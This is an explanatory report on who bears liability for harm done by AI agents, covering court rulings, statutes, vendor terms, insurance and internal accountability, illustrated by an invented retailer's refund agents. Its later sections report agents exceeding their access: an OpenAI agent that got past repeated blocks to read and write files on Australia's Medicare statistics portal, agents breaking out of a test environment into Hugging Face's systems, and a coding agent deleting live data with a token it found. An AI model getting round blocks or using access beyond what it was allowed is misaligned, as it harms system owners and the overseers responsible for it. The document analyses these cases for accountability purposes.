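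In California, public prosecutors can seek up to $2,500 for each violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law. If 100 Californian customers received the retailer's letter and a court counted each letter as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $250,000 over refunds worth a few thousand dollars. A court would probably set a much lower penalty for an honest mistake, but a company that had ignored complaints for weeks would have a much weaker case for leniency.

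### Crimes that require intent

Most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind. Fraud, for example, generally requires that someone knowingly deceived the victim. The letter about the kettle was false, but nobody at the retailer knew that, and courts don't attribute intent to a language model. If a manager learns that the file is wrong and leaves it in place to save money, a prosecutor can after that identify a person who knew.

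This is harder when several people each know only part of the problem. A complaints clerk at the retailer may have noticed the odd refusals, and someone in IT may have seen the number 14 without knowing what the published terms allow. American courts disagree about how far they may combine what different employees knew.

Utah's legislature has dealt with part of the problem. StateScoop's *Utah closes potential loophole on AI-aided crimes* (2024) explains that people there can be held responsible if they commit a crime with generative AI or intentionally prompt it to commit one for them. But this still requires a person with the necessary intent, so it would be hard to apply to someone like the Australian gym customer, who only wanted a place in a class but whose assistant altered a booking system.

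### Why "the AI did it" fails as a defence

The beauty clinic argued that its chatbot worked autonomously and that no human controlled or decided its individual answers. The judges in Hamm accepted that the company may not have known how the chatbot arrived at an answer, but didn't think this mattered, because people had decided to put it on the website and had set the limits within which it worked. They compared it to software that assembles contracts from a customer's entries without human help, which the Federal Court of Justice had already treated as its operator's own conduct. They also took the company's quick repair of the chatbot as evidence that it had been in control.

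This suggests that a company's own corrections can count against it, but leaving an agent uncorrected is riskier. The violations could recur, and the company couldn't claim it didn't know about the fault.

The Munich regional court reached a similar result about Google in the same month (LG München I, 2026). In January 2026, Google's AI-generated search summaries had linked two publishers to subscription traps and other dubious practices, apparently by confusing them with other companies. The publishers complained in February, first by letter and email and then through Google's online form. Google replied three weeks later, asking for more information.

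Under German law, a search engine that only links to other people's pages is usually liable only after someone has alerted it to an obvious violation. The Munich judges refused to apply this rule to Google's AI summaries because these opened with "Yes", organised the material in their own way and made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The judges added that Google alone could influence the system and could check a summary against its sources. They also saw no need for the special protection that search engines enjoy, since people can use the internet without AI summaries. Google argued that users know they should check such answers, but the judges replied that a speaker is normally liable for a false statement even if the audience could have discovered that it was false.

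The ruling granted an interim injunction but no damages. German law allows such an injunction without the defendant being at fault, whereas damages usually require fault, so neither the Munich nor the Hamm ruling shows whether a claim for damages would succeed. Google said it would appeal (Foo, 2026, *Google on the hook for what its AI tells users, court rules*).

Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (2026) describes these and two earlier German rulings as converging on the same principle. It omits a contrary decision from 1 June 2026, four days after the Munich ruling. According to *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by the law firm Grünecker, the Berlin Regional Court II rejected trademark and unfair-competition claims because users understand AI summaries as drawn from other people's websites, and the search engine supplies only the technical framework. The firm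 finds this view closer to how AI search works and warns that operators would block too much if they were liable for every summary.

The disagreement matters much more to search engines than to the retailer. In its letter, the retailer tells a customer what it has decided under its own terms. It isn't summarising anyone else's website, so even the Berlin reasoning offers it little protection.

Some American states have excluded the defence by statute. Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code (2026), passed as AB 316, bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The section took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers both vendors and deployers. The retailer therefore couldn't argue that the policy agent refused the refund on its own. Defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others,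 so the retailer could argue that the customer's loss had another cause or that the vendor was partly at fault.

In practice, the forbidden and permitted defences may be hard to separate, because a company could use the same logs to argue that the agent acted alone, which the section forbids, and that nobody could have foreseen the agent's action, which the section allows. The technology association TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had worried that judges would exclude such evidence, and an amendment in September 2025 clarified that judges may admit it. The California Senate Rules Committee knew of no case in which the forbidden defence had succeeded. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

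Utah's rule, in the Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), says that when someone violates a statute enforced by the state's consumer-protection division, it is no defence that generative AI made the illegal statement, carried out the illegal act or helped with the violation. The rule defines generative AI as covering only systems designed to simulate human conversation with a consumer. That could include an agent that writes to customers, but perhaps not the policy agent, which never communicates with them. Even if the definition excludes the policy agent, the retailer wouldn't gain a defence, since the ordinary consumer statutes would still apply to its decision.

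### California's case against OpenAI

Newer cases concern agents' actions as well as chatbots' text. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had left a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state of California sued OpenAI on 16 November. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims. The first, under the Unfair Competition Law, is that OpenAI made misleading statements about safety and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without authorisation. The second is public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people.

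For both claims, the state has to show what OpenAI did and knew, not what the agents intended. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), the state argues that the intrusion was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose an inadequate environment for testing models it knew to be dangerous. The complaint also relies on OpenAI's own report that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified. That reply may make OpenAI look less unusual, but it also makes it harder to argue that the problem was unforeseeable.

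The state is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of the 80 reported incidents as one violation, the total would be $200,000 per defendant, a trivial amount for OpenAI. The state's other requests could have much greater consequences. It wants the court to order changes in how the company works and to make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court had ruled on the allegations at the time of filing, and a first judgment could take years.

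### The AI Agent Accountability Act

On 1 October 2026, US senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced a bill on hacking by AI agents. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that the bill would apply the federal anti-hacking law to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss by hacking. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions. Federal and state attorneys general could also go to court to stop them. Despite the article's title, the bill would make companies and people liable, not the agents.

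It isn't obvious whose recklessness would count. In MeriTalk's summary, the agent causes the damage recklessly, but an agent has no state of mind for a court to examine. Hawley, quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, instead refers to users who "deploy the agents in a reckless way". Recklessness by users would be easier to prove. For example, a court could ask whether a company had left powerful passwords where the agent could use them.

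The bill's chances of passing are doubtful. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, notes that Hawley's position is at odds with much of his party and with the White House, which prefers voluntary commitments. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its current term ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and the senators would have to reintroduce it. Even if it passed, it wouldn't help the customer with the kettle, because refusing a refund isn't hacking. The bill would matter to the retailer if one of its agents used a password it had found to enter a supplier's system.

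### Does existing law leave gaps?

Those who think existing law is sufficient can point out that Air Canada, the beauty clinic and Google all lost under rules that were not written for AI. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) takes the Canadian and Hamm decisions as early signs that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other content on a company's website. Existing law is sufficient for the customer with the kettle, who has a good contract claim. Her main obstacle is that few people go to court over €60.

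However, liability was easier to establish in these cases because in each one a company's own system had made a false statement, and the claimant could take a screenshot of it. They are a poor guide to who is liable when an agent causes harm through a series of actions, or when the harm involves several companies.

Critics say one liability gap comes from rules that depend on intent. If a salesman lies to a customer, she may have a claim for fraud, which can bring higher damages than a claim for breach of contract. If an agent makes the same false statement, she may be unable to show that anyone meant to deceive her. Companies could then be better off using an agent than an employee. Consumer law closes much of this gap because it usually doesn't require intent, but it doesn't always let the customer herself claim damages.

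Courts generally ask whether a company could have foreseen the kind of harm, not the exact sequence of events, so an agent's unpredictability is a smaller obstacle to liability than it may seem. Nobody at PocketOS could have predicted that an agent would find that particular token and use it to delete that volume. But after several widely reported cases, a company can hardly claim that it could not have foreseen a coding agent deleting live data. This defense is stronger for new kinds of failure, such as one agent copying a forbidden shortcut from another's records, but it weakens each time somebody publishes an example.

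According to Krishnan, Chris Painter, head of the evaluation organisation METR, told the Senate that agents act so quickly and in such numbers that detailed human supervision is often impossible. A company could cite this to argue that reasonable care can't require a person to check every action. A claimant could reply that a careful company wouldn't have given so much power to something it couldn't supervise. Courts will have to choose between these arguments, and their choice may matter more than any AI-specific statute.

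Long chains of agents are the hardest cases in practice, because someone has to prove which agent failed. Suppose a customer's own AI assistant files the claim with the wrong purchase date, the retailer's intake agent doesn't check the date against the order, and the policy agent refuses the refund. The retailer can blame the assistant, the assistant's supplier can blame the retailer, and each may hold logs that the customer can't see. She only has to prove the real date in a contract claim, but in a negligence claim she has to trace the error. The withdrawn AI Liability Directive might have helped her do that if the system counted as high-risk. The Product Liability Directive helps with proof and makes each liable company responsible for the whole loss, but only for the kinds of damage it covers.

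A proposal from Harvard uses the law on animals as a model for closing such gaps. An animal can cause harm that its keeper neither intended nor could have predicted in detail, and courts have handled such cases for centuries without considering the animal's intent. Under common law, the keeper of a wild animal is strictly liable for the harm it does, meaning liable even if the keeper was careful. The keeper of a domestic animal is strictly liable only if he knew, or should have known, that this particular animal was dangerous. Similarly, a company could be strictly liable for harm done by an agent with broad powers over live systems, but for harm done by a more limited agent only if that agent had already shown signs of trouble.

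The comparison works less well for known dangers. A keeper learns from a dog's first bite that the dog is dangerous, but thousands of companies may run copies of the same model. A court would have to decide whether an accident at one of them counts as a warning to the others. If it does, the rule for domestic animals would soon amount to strict liability for every widely used agent.

German law offers a middle course that may suit companies better. Under section 833 of the Civil Code, the keeper of an animal is normally liable without fault, but the keeper of a domestic animal that serves his occupation can avoid liability by proving that he took the necessary care. Under a similar rule for agents, the retailer could defend itself by showing that it had tested the agent, limited its permissions and kept records. The customer would no longer have to prove that these precautions were inadequate.

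None of these versions settles who the keeper is. The vendor trained the model and can change it, while the retailer chose the agent's task and gave it access to the payment system. If both count as keepers, the customer can sue either, and the two companies then have to work out between themselves who bears the loss.

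## Dividing the loss between company, vendor and insurer

Once the retailer in the example has compensated a customer, or lost money on refunds it didn't owe, it may be able to recover part of the loss from the vendor under their contract or from an insurer under a policy. The customer agreed to neither arrangement and can still claim the whole amount from the retailer. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) points out that the law and the contracts are moving in opposite directions. US senators want to make the companies that build and run agents liable, while one of the largest providers has drafted terms that put the responsibility on its customers.

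### Standard vendor terms

The retailer can rent a model from a large company such as OpenAI or Anthropic and build its own agents, or it can buy a finished agent from a smaller vendor that rents the model. The large companies' published terms leave nearly all the risk of a wrong decision with the customer.

Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), a customer that uses OpenAI's agents is "responsible for actions they take and content they share on your behalf". The customer also has to set limits, review what the agents do and take responsibility for their payments. If an agent pays the wrong person, the customer has to take it up with the bank or payment provider.

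OpenAI's services agreement covers companies that build their own agents on its models. The May 2025 version made the customer "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs" and capped OpenAI's liability at what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months, except in cases such as gross negligence. A newer version, which took effect in January 2026, keeps the 12-month cap, according to ConductAtlas, a website that summarises companies' terms.

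Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* follow the same pattern. The customer has to judge whether the model's output suits its purpose and where a person should review it. Anthropic doesn't promise that the output is accurate. It limits its liability, even for negligence, to the fees from the previous 12 months and excludes indirect losses, in which it includes lost profits and lost data. Lost data was the main damage at PocketOS. Reworked notes that Microsoft and Google have similar terms.

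Such caps apply only as far as the law allows. German courts, for example, rarely let a company exclude liability for gross negligence in its standard terms, even when the customer is another company. But Irish law governs Anthropic's contracts with EU customers, and an arbitrator in Dublin decides disputes.

The caps are even lower for trial versions. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit its liability for beta services to $1,000 or a year's fees, whichever is less. The retailer should check whether any of its four agents uses a feature that the vendor labels as beta or preview.

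### Indemnities in both directions

An indemnity is a promise to cover the cost of an outsider's claim against the other company. OpenAI and Anthropic both give one for intellectual property claims. It would help if a writer alleged that the retailer's agent had copied her text, but it wouldn't cover a wrong refusal or a house fire.

Both companies exclude several cases from this promise, including output that the customer should have known was infringing, and trademark claims over output used in trade. OpenAI also gives no indemnity if the customer used the output "in combination with products or services" from elsewhere. This exception matters especially for agents because their output normally goes into other software, such as the retailer's order database. Read literally, it could exclude most agents. Anthropic's exception is narrower because it applies only to the extent that the claim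 arises from the combination.

The customer also has to indemnify the vendor. Under the 2025 agreement, OpenAI's customers had to cover claims related to the applications they built. If the owner of the burnt house sued OpenAI, the retailer might have had to pay for OpenAI's defence and any damages. Anthropic asks for less. Its customers must cover claims about the data they supplied or about breaches of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), which includes guidelines for agents and for services that deal with consumers.

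The liability caps in these contracts don't apply to indemnities on either side. A vendor whose model makes a wrong decision therefore owes the retailer at most a year's fees, but the retailer could owe the vendor any amount under its indemnity.

### What a deployer can try to negotiate

British law shows why a company that deploys an agent needs special contract clauses. Mondaq's *Spotlight On Agentic AI* uses the example of an agent that pays refunds. By default, the supplier must work with reasonable care and skill. A supplier that developed and tested the agent properly has met this duty even if the agent pays the wrong people, and suppliers are usually unwilling to guarantee accuracy.

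Suppliers have a fair argument for this, because the retailer writes the policy file, the instructions and the permissions, and the vendor may never see them. Mondaq's *AI In Commercial Contracts* explains that suppliers don't want to bear risks they can't observe or control, and that they increasingly tie their promises to a documented specification. But only the vendor can change the model, and a defect in it affects all customers at once. A sensible contract would therefore make the retailer bear losses from its policy file and the vendor bear losses from a defective update.

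The retailer needs records to enforce such a contract. It should keep its own logs of each input, output and tool call, with the model version, and the contract should require the vendor to preserve its records after an incident. For some models, Anthropic may keep inputs and outputs for its own safety reviews even if it has agreed with the customer not to store them, but the retailer can't count on getting that data as evidence.

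A clause requiring notice of model changes may be the most useful one for the retailer, because all four agents use the same model. In *Your AI Contract Is Probably Not Addressing One Important Question*, Walter (2026) recommends asking for advance notice, a period in which the old version remains available, and a right to leave if a change disrupts the business. OpenAI's 2025 agreement promised notice only if an update materially reduced what the service could do, and the customer then had five business days to decide whether to leave. An update that makes the model slightly worse at reading returns terms might not count as a material reduction. With 60 days' notice, the retailer could run both versions on a few hundred old claims and compare the results.

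The retailer should also ask the vendor to report serious faults found at other customers, since a problem with dates at one shop could also occur at every other shop using the same model. This clause puts little burden on the vendor unless the vendor has to admit a fault in writing.

The retailer probably can't get an indemnity for wrong decisions in general, although National Law Review's *Updating the Boilerplate and Post-Signature Governance* (2026) advises customers to ask for a tailored one, and even for a warranty that outputs will be accurate. The retailer has a better chance of getting an indemnity for a few failures that the vendor controls, such as a security breach at the vendor that exposes the retailer's passwords, or an update installed without the agreed notice. It could also ask for a higher liability cap on these, for example three years' fees.

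How much a company gets depends mostly on its size. Torkin Manes' *When Vendors Add AI* (2026) recommends that customers draft their own AI terms, but says the detail will depend partly on the value and length of the deal. A bank that spends millions a year can negotiate, but the retailer in this example, which pays €18,000 a year, will probably have to accept the online terms.

Small customers can have little choice about a vendor's terms. National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms* reports that Meta recently planned to make business customers fully responsible for AI errors, and that businesses that disagreed would have had to stop using its products commercially. *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20* (Southern, 2026) reports that Meta paused the terms in November, so they are not in force.

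Smaller agent vendors may accept more liability because they need customers. But a startup can pay an indemnity only from its own money and insurance, and what it can recover from its model supplier is probably capped at a year's fees.

### What ordinary insurance covers

Until recently, most business policies didn't mention AI at all. Insurers call this silent cover, because a policy that neither includes nor excludes AI may still pay for a loss that AI caused. The law firm Fenwick gives the examples of a cyber policy that pays for a data breach involving an AI system and a technology liability policy that pays for software errors. The type of loss determines which policy applies:

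| Loss at the invented retailer | Policy that could apply | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A heater causes a fire after an agent dismissed the complaint | General liability | New AI exclusions |
| An agent's letter falsely accuses a courier of theft | General liability | New AI exclusions |
| An attacker uses an agent to steal customer data | Cyber | The insurer's security conditions |
| A business client sues because a paid service gave wrong advice | Professional liability | Many retailers don't have this cover |
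| Shareholders sue the managers over the refund service | Directors' and officers' liability | AI exclusions at some insurers |
| The agents pay refunds that nobody was owed | Usually none | Nobody has a claim against the retailer |

The last row is the most important for the refund service. Liability policies pay when someone else has a claim against the company, and crime policies pay for theft. But in the policy-file error, the retailer gave its own money away. Customers who were wrongly refused a refund do have claims, but insurers generally don't pay a debt that the company already owed under its own contracts. At most, the policy might cover legal costs.

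### The exclusions introduced in 2026

In the United States, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes model clauses that many insurers use, usually after filing them with state regulators. ISO introduced three generative AI exclusions for general liability policies, with a proposed effective date of 1 January 2026 (PropertyCasualty360, 2025).

The broadest form removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), form CG 40 48, removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. The third form, CG 35 08, is for a separate policy covering harm caused by products and finished work, and excludes injury or damage "arising out of" generative AI.

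American courts have often read those three words broadly, so that a loose causal link is enough. In the heater case, the insurer could argue that the fire arose out of the agent's reply, and the retailer could answer that it arose out of a faulty plug. Courts also tend to interpret unclear exclusions against the insurer, so the outcome is hard to predict.

Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the definition of generative AI, which covers any system that is trained on data and can create "content or responses". That includes an agent built on a language model but not a refund program with fixed rules, so the exclusion wouldn't apply if the old program had sent the same reply about the heater.

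The forms are optional, though an insurer may charge more to leave them out. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) quotes a lawyer who sees a growing number of insurers filing to use them. *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* explains that insurers outside the United States often adopt ISO's wording too, so the retailer should check its European policy at the next renewal. The American insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much wider exclusion for directors' and professional liability, which applies to almost any use of AI.

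### Why insurers fear a shared model

Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance a year of a €100,000 loss. The insurer can expect 10 losses a year, totaling €1 million, so each customer has to pay at least €1,000 a year to cover the claims.

If the losses are independent, the yearly total stays close to that figure. The standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3.1 losses, and the chance of more than 20 losses is below 0.2%. An insurer with €2 million available can pay all claims almost every year.

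Now suppose all 1,000 companies use the same model, and a loss happens only when a faulty update affects all of them. The expected total is still €1 million a year, but each year there is a 99% chance of no claims and a 1% chance of €100 million in claims. The insurer would need a century of premiums to save that much, and there is an almost 10% chance that such an update occurs within the first ten years.

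Real portfolios lie between these extremes, since companies give their agents different tasks and limits. An insurer can also spread its policies over several models. If four models each served 250 of the companies and failed independently, one model's failure would cost €25 million, though the chance of at least one failure a year would be about 4%. But models from different developers often make the same mistakes, so the benefit is probably smaller.

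Ordinary software has already caused losses of this kind. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world on the same day. Insurers typically limit the total they will pay for one such event, so a company could receive less from its policy when many others have the same problem.

### Policies written for AI

Some insurers sell cover for what others exclude. The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy for errors by chatbots and other AI tools, with insurers at Lloyd's of London bearing the risk. According to the Financial Times, the policy pays out only if the tool performs worse than expected, for example if its share of correct answers falls from 95% to 85%, so a single mistake isn't enough.

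The outdated policy file would have about that effect on the retailer, lowering its service from roughly 96% correct to 86%. The insurer could still object that the agents followed the file as accurately as before. The retailer should ask the insurer about this exact case before buying cover and get the answer in writing.

Insurers have little history for pricing such policies, so they want evidence about how an agent behaves. One source is AIUC-1, a certification standard for agents published in 2025 by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that also arranges insurance. It covers areas such as security, reliability and accountability. Auditors examine the controls, and the agent must pass technical tests at least every quarter to keep its certificate.

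A certificate can show that a vendor has tried to break its own agent, which many customers couldn't check themselves. But it covers the vendor's product, so auditors wouldn't find the retailer's outdated file or its payment account with the €5,000 limit. The company behind the standard gains from strict tests if it shares in the losses, but from lenient ones if it mainly earns money on certificates and commissions.

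### Who bears the retailer's €60,000

The outdated policy file cost the invented retailer €60,000 in five days. The vendor owes nothing, because the retailer's own staff failed to update the file. If a defective model update had caused the same loss and the retailer could prove that the vendor had broken the contract, the cap would limit the vendor's share to €18,000, a year's fees.

Suppose also that the retailer has an insurance policy that covers wrong payments by agents, with a deductible of €25,000, so the retailer bears the first €25,000 of each loss itself.

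| Cause and insurance | Vendor pays | Insurer pays | Retailer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated file, no AI policy | €0 | €0 | €60,000 |
| Outdated file, AI policy | €0 | €35,000 | €25,000 |
| Defective update, no AI policy | €18,000 | €0 | €42,000 |
| Defective update, AI policy | €18,000 | €17,000 | €25,000 |

In the last row, the vendor's payment benefits only the insurer, assuming the insurer subtracts the €18,000 before applying the deductible. If the policy let the retailer put the vendor's money towards its deductible first, the retailer would bear only €7,000 of the loss, but few buyers would think to ask about this clause.

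The estimate that the vendor would pay €18,000 is also optimistic. The retailer would have to prove the breach and persuade the arbitrator that refunds paid by mistake are a direct loss, and its legal fees could exceed what it recovers.

The deductible also changes the retailer's incentives. The error costs €12,000 a day, so if someone notices after two days, the retailer bears the entire €24,000 loss. From the third day on, nearly all of the additional loss falls on the insurer. An insurer that understands this will require the retailer to monitor its approvals and report problems quickly, and may refuse to pay if the retailer fails to do so.

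## Deciding who in the company answers for an agent

An insurer can require the invented retailer to monitor its refund approvals, but nobody at the retailer has that job. A clerk in customer service had mistyped the return window in the policy file before the agents sent 1,800 wrong refusals. The head of customer service had decided that refusals needed no review. A developer in IT had built the policy agent to read the file without comparing it with the published terms. Several of these people could have prevented the error, and all of them had sensible reasons for what they did.

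### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this difficulty in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to what a government does that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson rejected always holding the person at the top responsible, partly because leaders can turn "taking responsibility" into a ritual without consequences for them. He also rejected holding the whole group responsible, because that treats an official who objected to a plan like one who pushed it through. He argued that people are responsible for an outcome if they contributed to it, by acting or failing to act, and had no excuse such as unavoidable ignorance or compulsion. He did not accept the excuse that someone else would have done the same.

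By this standard, the retailer's clerk is responsible for a typing error. The head of customer service is responsible for something more serious, because she knew nobody would look at refusals. The developer's share depends on whether he could have known the file might be wrong. The company therefore has to find out what each person knew months earlier, which is slow and gives everyone a reason to claim to remember little. In a 2014 article, Thompson put more weight on responsibility for how an organisation is designed. A company can assign that responsibility before anything goes wrong.

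### Whether learning machines leave a gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that people normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because that person knows what it will do and can control it. A machine that learns from experience may act on rules that no person wrote or could have predicted, so nobody meets these conditions. Society must then either give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept that it can't fairly hold anyone responsible for some of what they do.

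Johannes Himmelreich (2019) disputes this for autonomous weapons in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*. He argues that a commander can control whether a weapon causes harm without controlling its every action, because she can decide not to use it. Daniel Tigard goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). He argues that holding someone responsible covers several practices, such as demanding an explanation or imposing a penalty, and that these remain available when AI is involved.

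Much of the disagreement is about what responsibility requires. Matthias has a point if it means deserving blame for one sentence in a letter, because perhaps nobody at the retailer could have predicted that an agent would call a scorched plug normal. But if it means having to explain the reply, repair the harm and prevent a repeat, unpredictability is a poor excuse, since the retailer knew about it when it installed the agent. Most of the accidents described so far don't raise Matthias's problem. At PocketOS, for example, a person had left a powerful token in a file.

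Companies can also make the opposite mistake and blame someone who had little control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares this to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the technical system, and the nearest human operator takes the blame. In one of her cases, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, early accounts blamed the control-room operators, but an indicator light had misled them. The light showed only that the system had signaled a valve to close, but the valve was stuck open.

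Experiments on driving suggest that bystanders judge in a similar way. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people to assign blame for crashes in which a person and a machine shared control of the car. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than the person. The experiments used short written scenarios, so they are only indirect evidence about a refund service. Still, a reviewer who approved a wrong €240 refund should expect more than her share of the blame.

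### Cause, authority and answerability

When people at a company ask who was responsible for a mistake, they often confuse what caused it, who authorised it and who has to answer for it.

A step is a cause of an outcome if changing that step would have prevented the outcome. The retailer can test for this by rerunning refused claims in its test system with the correct policy file. A model may decide the same claim differently each time, so staff should run each claim several times. If the policy agent refuses a claim in all 20 runs with the wrong file and in none with the correct one, the wrong file caused the refusal. There may be other causes too, since a check against the published terms would also have prevented it.

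An agent's authority is what someone entitled to grant it has allowed the agent to do. If the payment agent sends €300 without approval, it acts within its permission but exceeds its authority, because the head of finance has authorised only €100.

Answerability is the duty to explain what happened, put it right and change whatever allowed it. A person can have this duty without having caused or authorised the action. The agent made the €300 payment and nobody authorised it, but a person still has to recover the money and lower the account's limit.

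### How companies lose track

To find the cause, staff need to follow one case through the chain. Suppose the intake log identifies cases by message number, the policy log by order number, the payment log by time and the records log by email address. If a clerk needs 20 minutes to match one case across the four logs, matching 1,800 refusals takes 600 hours. If every log used the same case number, she would need only one search per case.

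Matching by time is also unreliable. The service sends about 1,500 automatic payments on an ordinary day, or roughly one a minute. If they go out at random moments, a payment shares its minute with at least one other about 65% of the time, so a log that shows only the account and the minute isn't enough to identify it reliably.

Logs can also lose entries without anyone noticing. OpenAI (2026) reports that in November 2025 it split one large service into smaller ones and misconfigured one of them, so some entries never reached the audit logs of its developer platform. A separate fault had disrupted the monitoring, and there was no alarm for a drop in entries. The company found out from a customer and opened an incident on 19 February 2026, about three months later.

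Shared credentials make it unclear who has authority, and they make an agent harder to stop. The person on duty at night will probably hesitate to block a payment account that the agent shares with the finance clerks, because the clerks couldn't pay anyone the next day.

Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, point out that a series of authorised steps can produce an outcome that nobody considered when authorising them. Suppose the retailer's intake agent is allowed to look up earlier orders from the same address to spot duplicates, the policy agent is allowed to take frequent returns into account, and the records agent has to give reasons for a refusal. A refusal letter could then reveal to a customer what her flatmate has been buying and sending back. Staff who look for a faulty step will find none, because the fault lies in the combination of steps, which nobody was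 responsible for approving.

Kurtz and Krawiecka also write that each transfer of work between agents can leave a gap in accountability, because companies rarely assign responsibility for it explicitly. They state that most organisations in 2026 can't say who is responsible when their AI systems cause harm. This is the judgement of two practitioners, not a survey result, but it is plausible. The surveys of unapproved agents found that many companies had discovered agents they hadn't known about, and a company can't assign an owner to an agent it doesn't know about.

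The paper estimates that companies have more than 80 machine identities for every person, but this includes every service account and every password that one program uses to log in to another, and only some of these belong to AI agents. The paper also describes the CrowdStrike outage as the work of an "ungoverned automated agent", although a faulty software update caused it. At the estimated ratio, a company with 1,000 staff would have more than 80,000 machine identities, which suggests that it couldn't give each one an attentive owner. It makes more sense to name an owner for each service and list the identities under it.

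### What delegation does to the people who delegate

Unclear responsibility may also change how people behave before anything goes wrong. Nils Köbis and colleagues (2025) tested this in 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, published in *Nature* as *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. In the basic task, participants reported the results of die rolls and earned more for higher numbers. Some reported the numbers themselves, while others had a program do it. They could instruct the program by writing a rule for each number, choosing examples for it to learn from, or setting a dial between accuracy and profit.

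About 95% of the participants who reported for themselves were honest. The share fell to about 75% with written rules and to between 12% and 16% with the dial, which let people ask for more money without telling the program to lie.

In further studies, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a person or a language model. They didn't ask the models to cheat more than they asked people to, but the models obeyed more often. When the instruction was to cheat as much as possible, GPT-4 complied in about 93% of cases and human agents in about 42%. In a task about reporting income for tax, the figures were 61% and 26%. Warnings built into the system helped most when they named the particular kind of cheating and appeared next to the participant's request.

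The participants were playing for small sums, and the models are now old, so the compliance rates are a poor guide to current agents. The dial's effect depends on people, who have changed less. If the head of customer service tells the AI refund agents to "keep costs down", she hasn't asked them to refuse valid claims, and she may never have to think about whether they do. A human clerk with the same target might refuse to turn away a customer who is plainly owed money. The person who sets a target for an agent should therefore also have to check how the agent meets it.

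People can also escape blame by delegating to other people. In Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher's *Shifting the Blame* (2012), one player could split money fairly or unfairly, or leave the choice to a second player. Recipients who got too little could then pay to punish the other players. When the second player chose the unfair split, the recipients punished mainly that player, although the first could have prevented it. A company can't usefully punish an agent, so blame shifted to an agent has no effect on anyone.

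### The Australian health-statistics portal

A case from 2026 raises the same questions between two organisations. On 18 June, OpenAI's research team had an internal model use the internet to research public spending on medicine. According to the transcript of the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), the agent was repeatedly blocked and found a way around the blocks. It read public and non-public files in a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and wrote files to the server. Services Australia, which runs the portal, had not authorised any of this.

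The damage was small. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI says the agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company found no evidence of access to patient records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor" and described the agent's contact with three other government bodies as "entirely normal". But documents released in November show that the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from one of the three, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

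OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, after a review of past agent runs. The company told Services Australia on 10 September, about 29 days later and 84 days after the break-in. According to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, a Romanian report that relies on Guardian Australia, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Marles in person on 1 September and didn't mention the break-in.

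The notice was an email, sent to an address meant for security tips from the public, that reported a "security vulnerability" and explained how a model had used it. Staff checked the inbox once a day and saw the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. The agency confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and the Prime Minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived. The right channel may not have been obvious, because Services Australia's *Report a cyber security system risk* directs people to report attacks on a different form, run by the Australian Signals Directorate, but a company whose agent has broken into a government system can also report it by phone.

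Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called both the delay and the form of the notice unacceptable. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing that the company should have told those affected much earlier. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports OpenAI's admission that its first responses "fell short".

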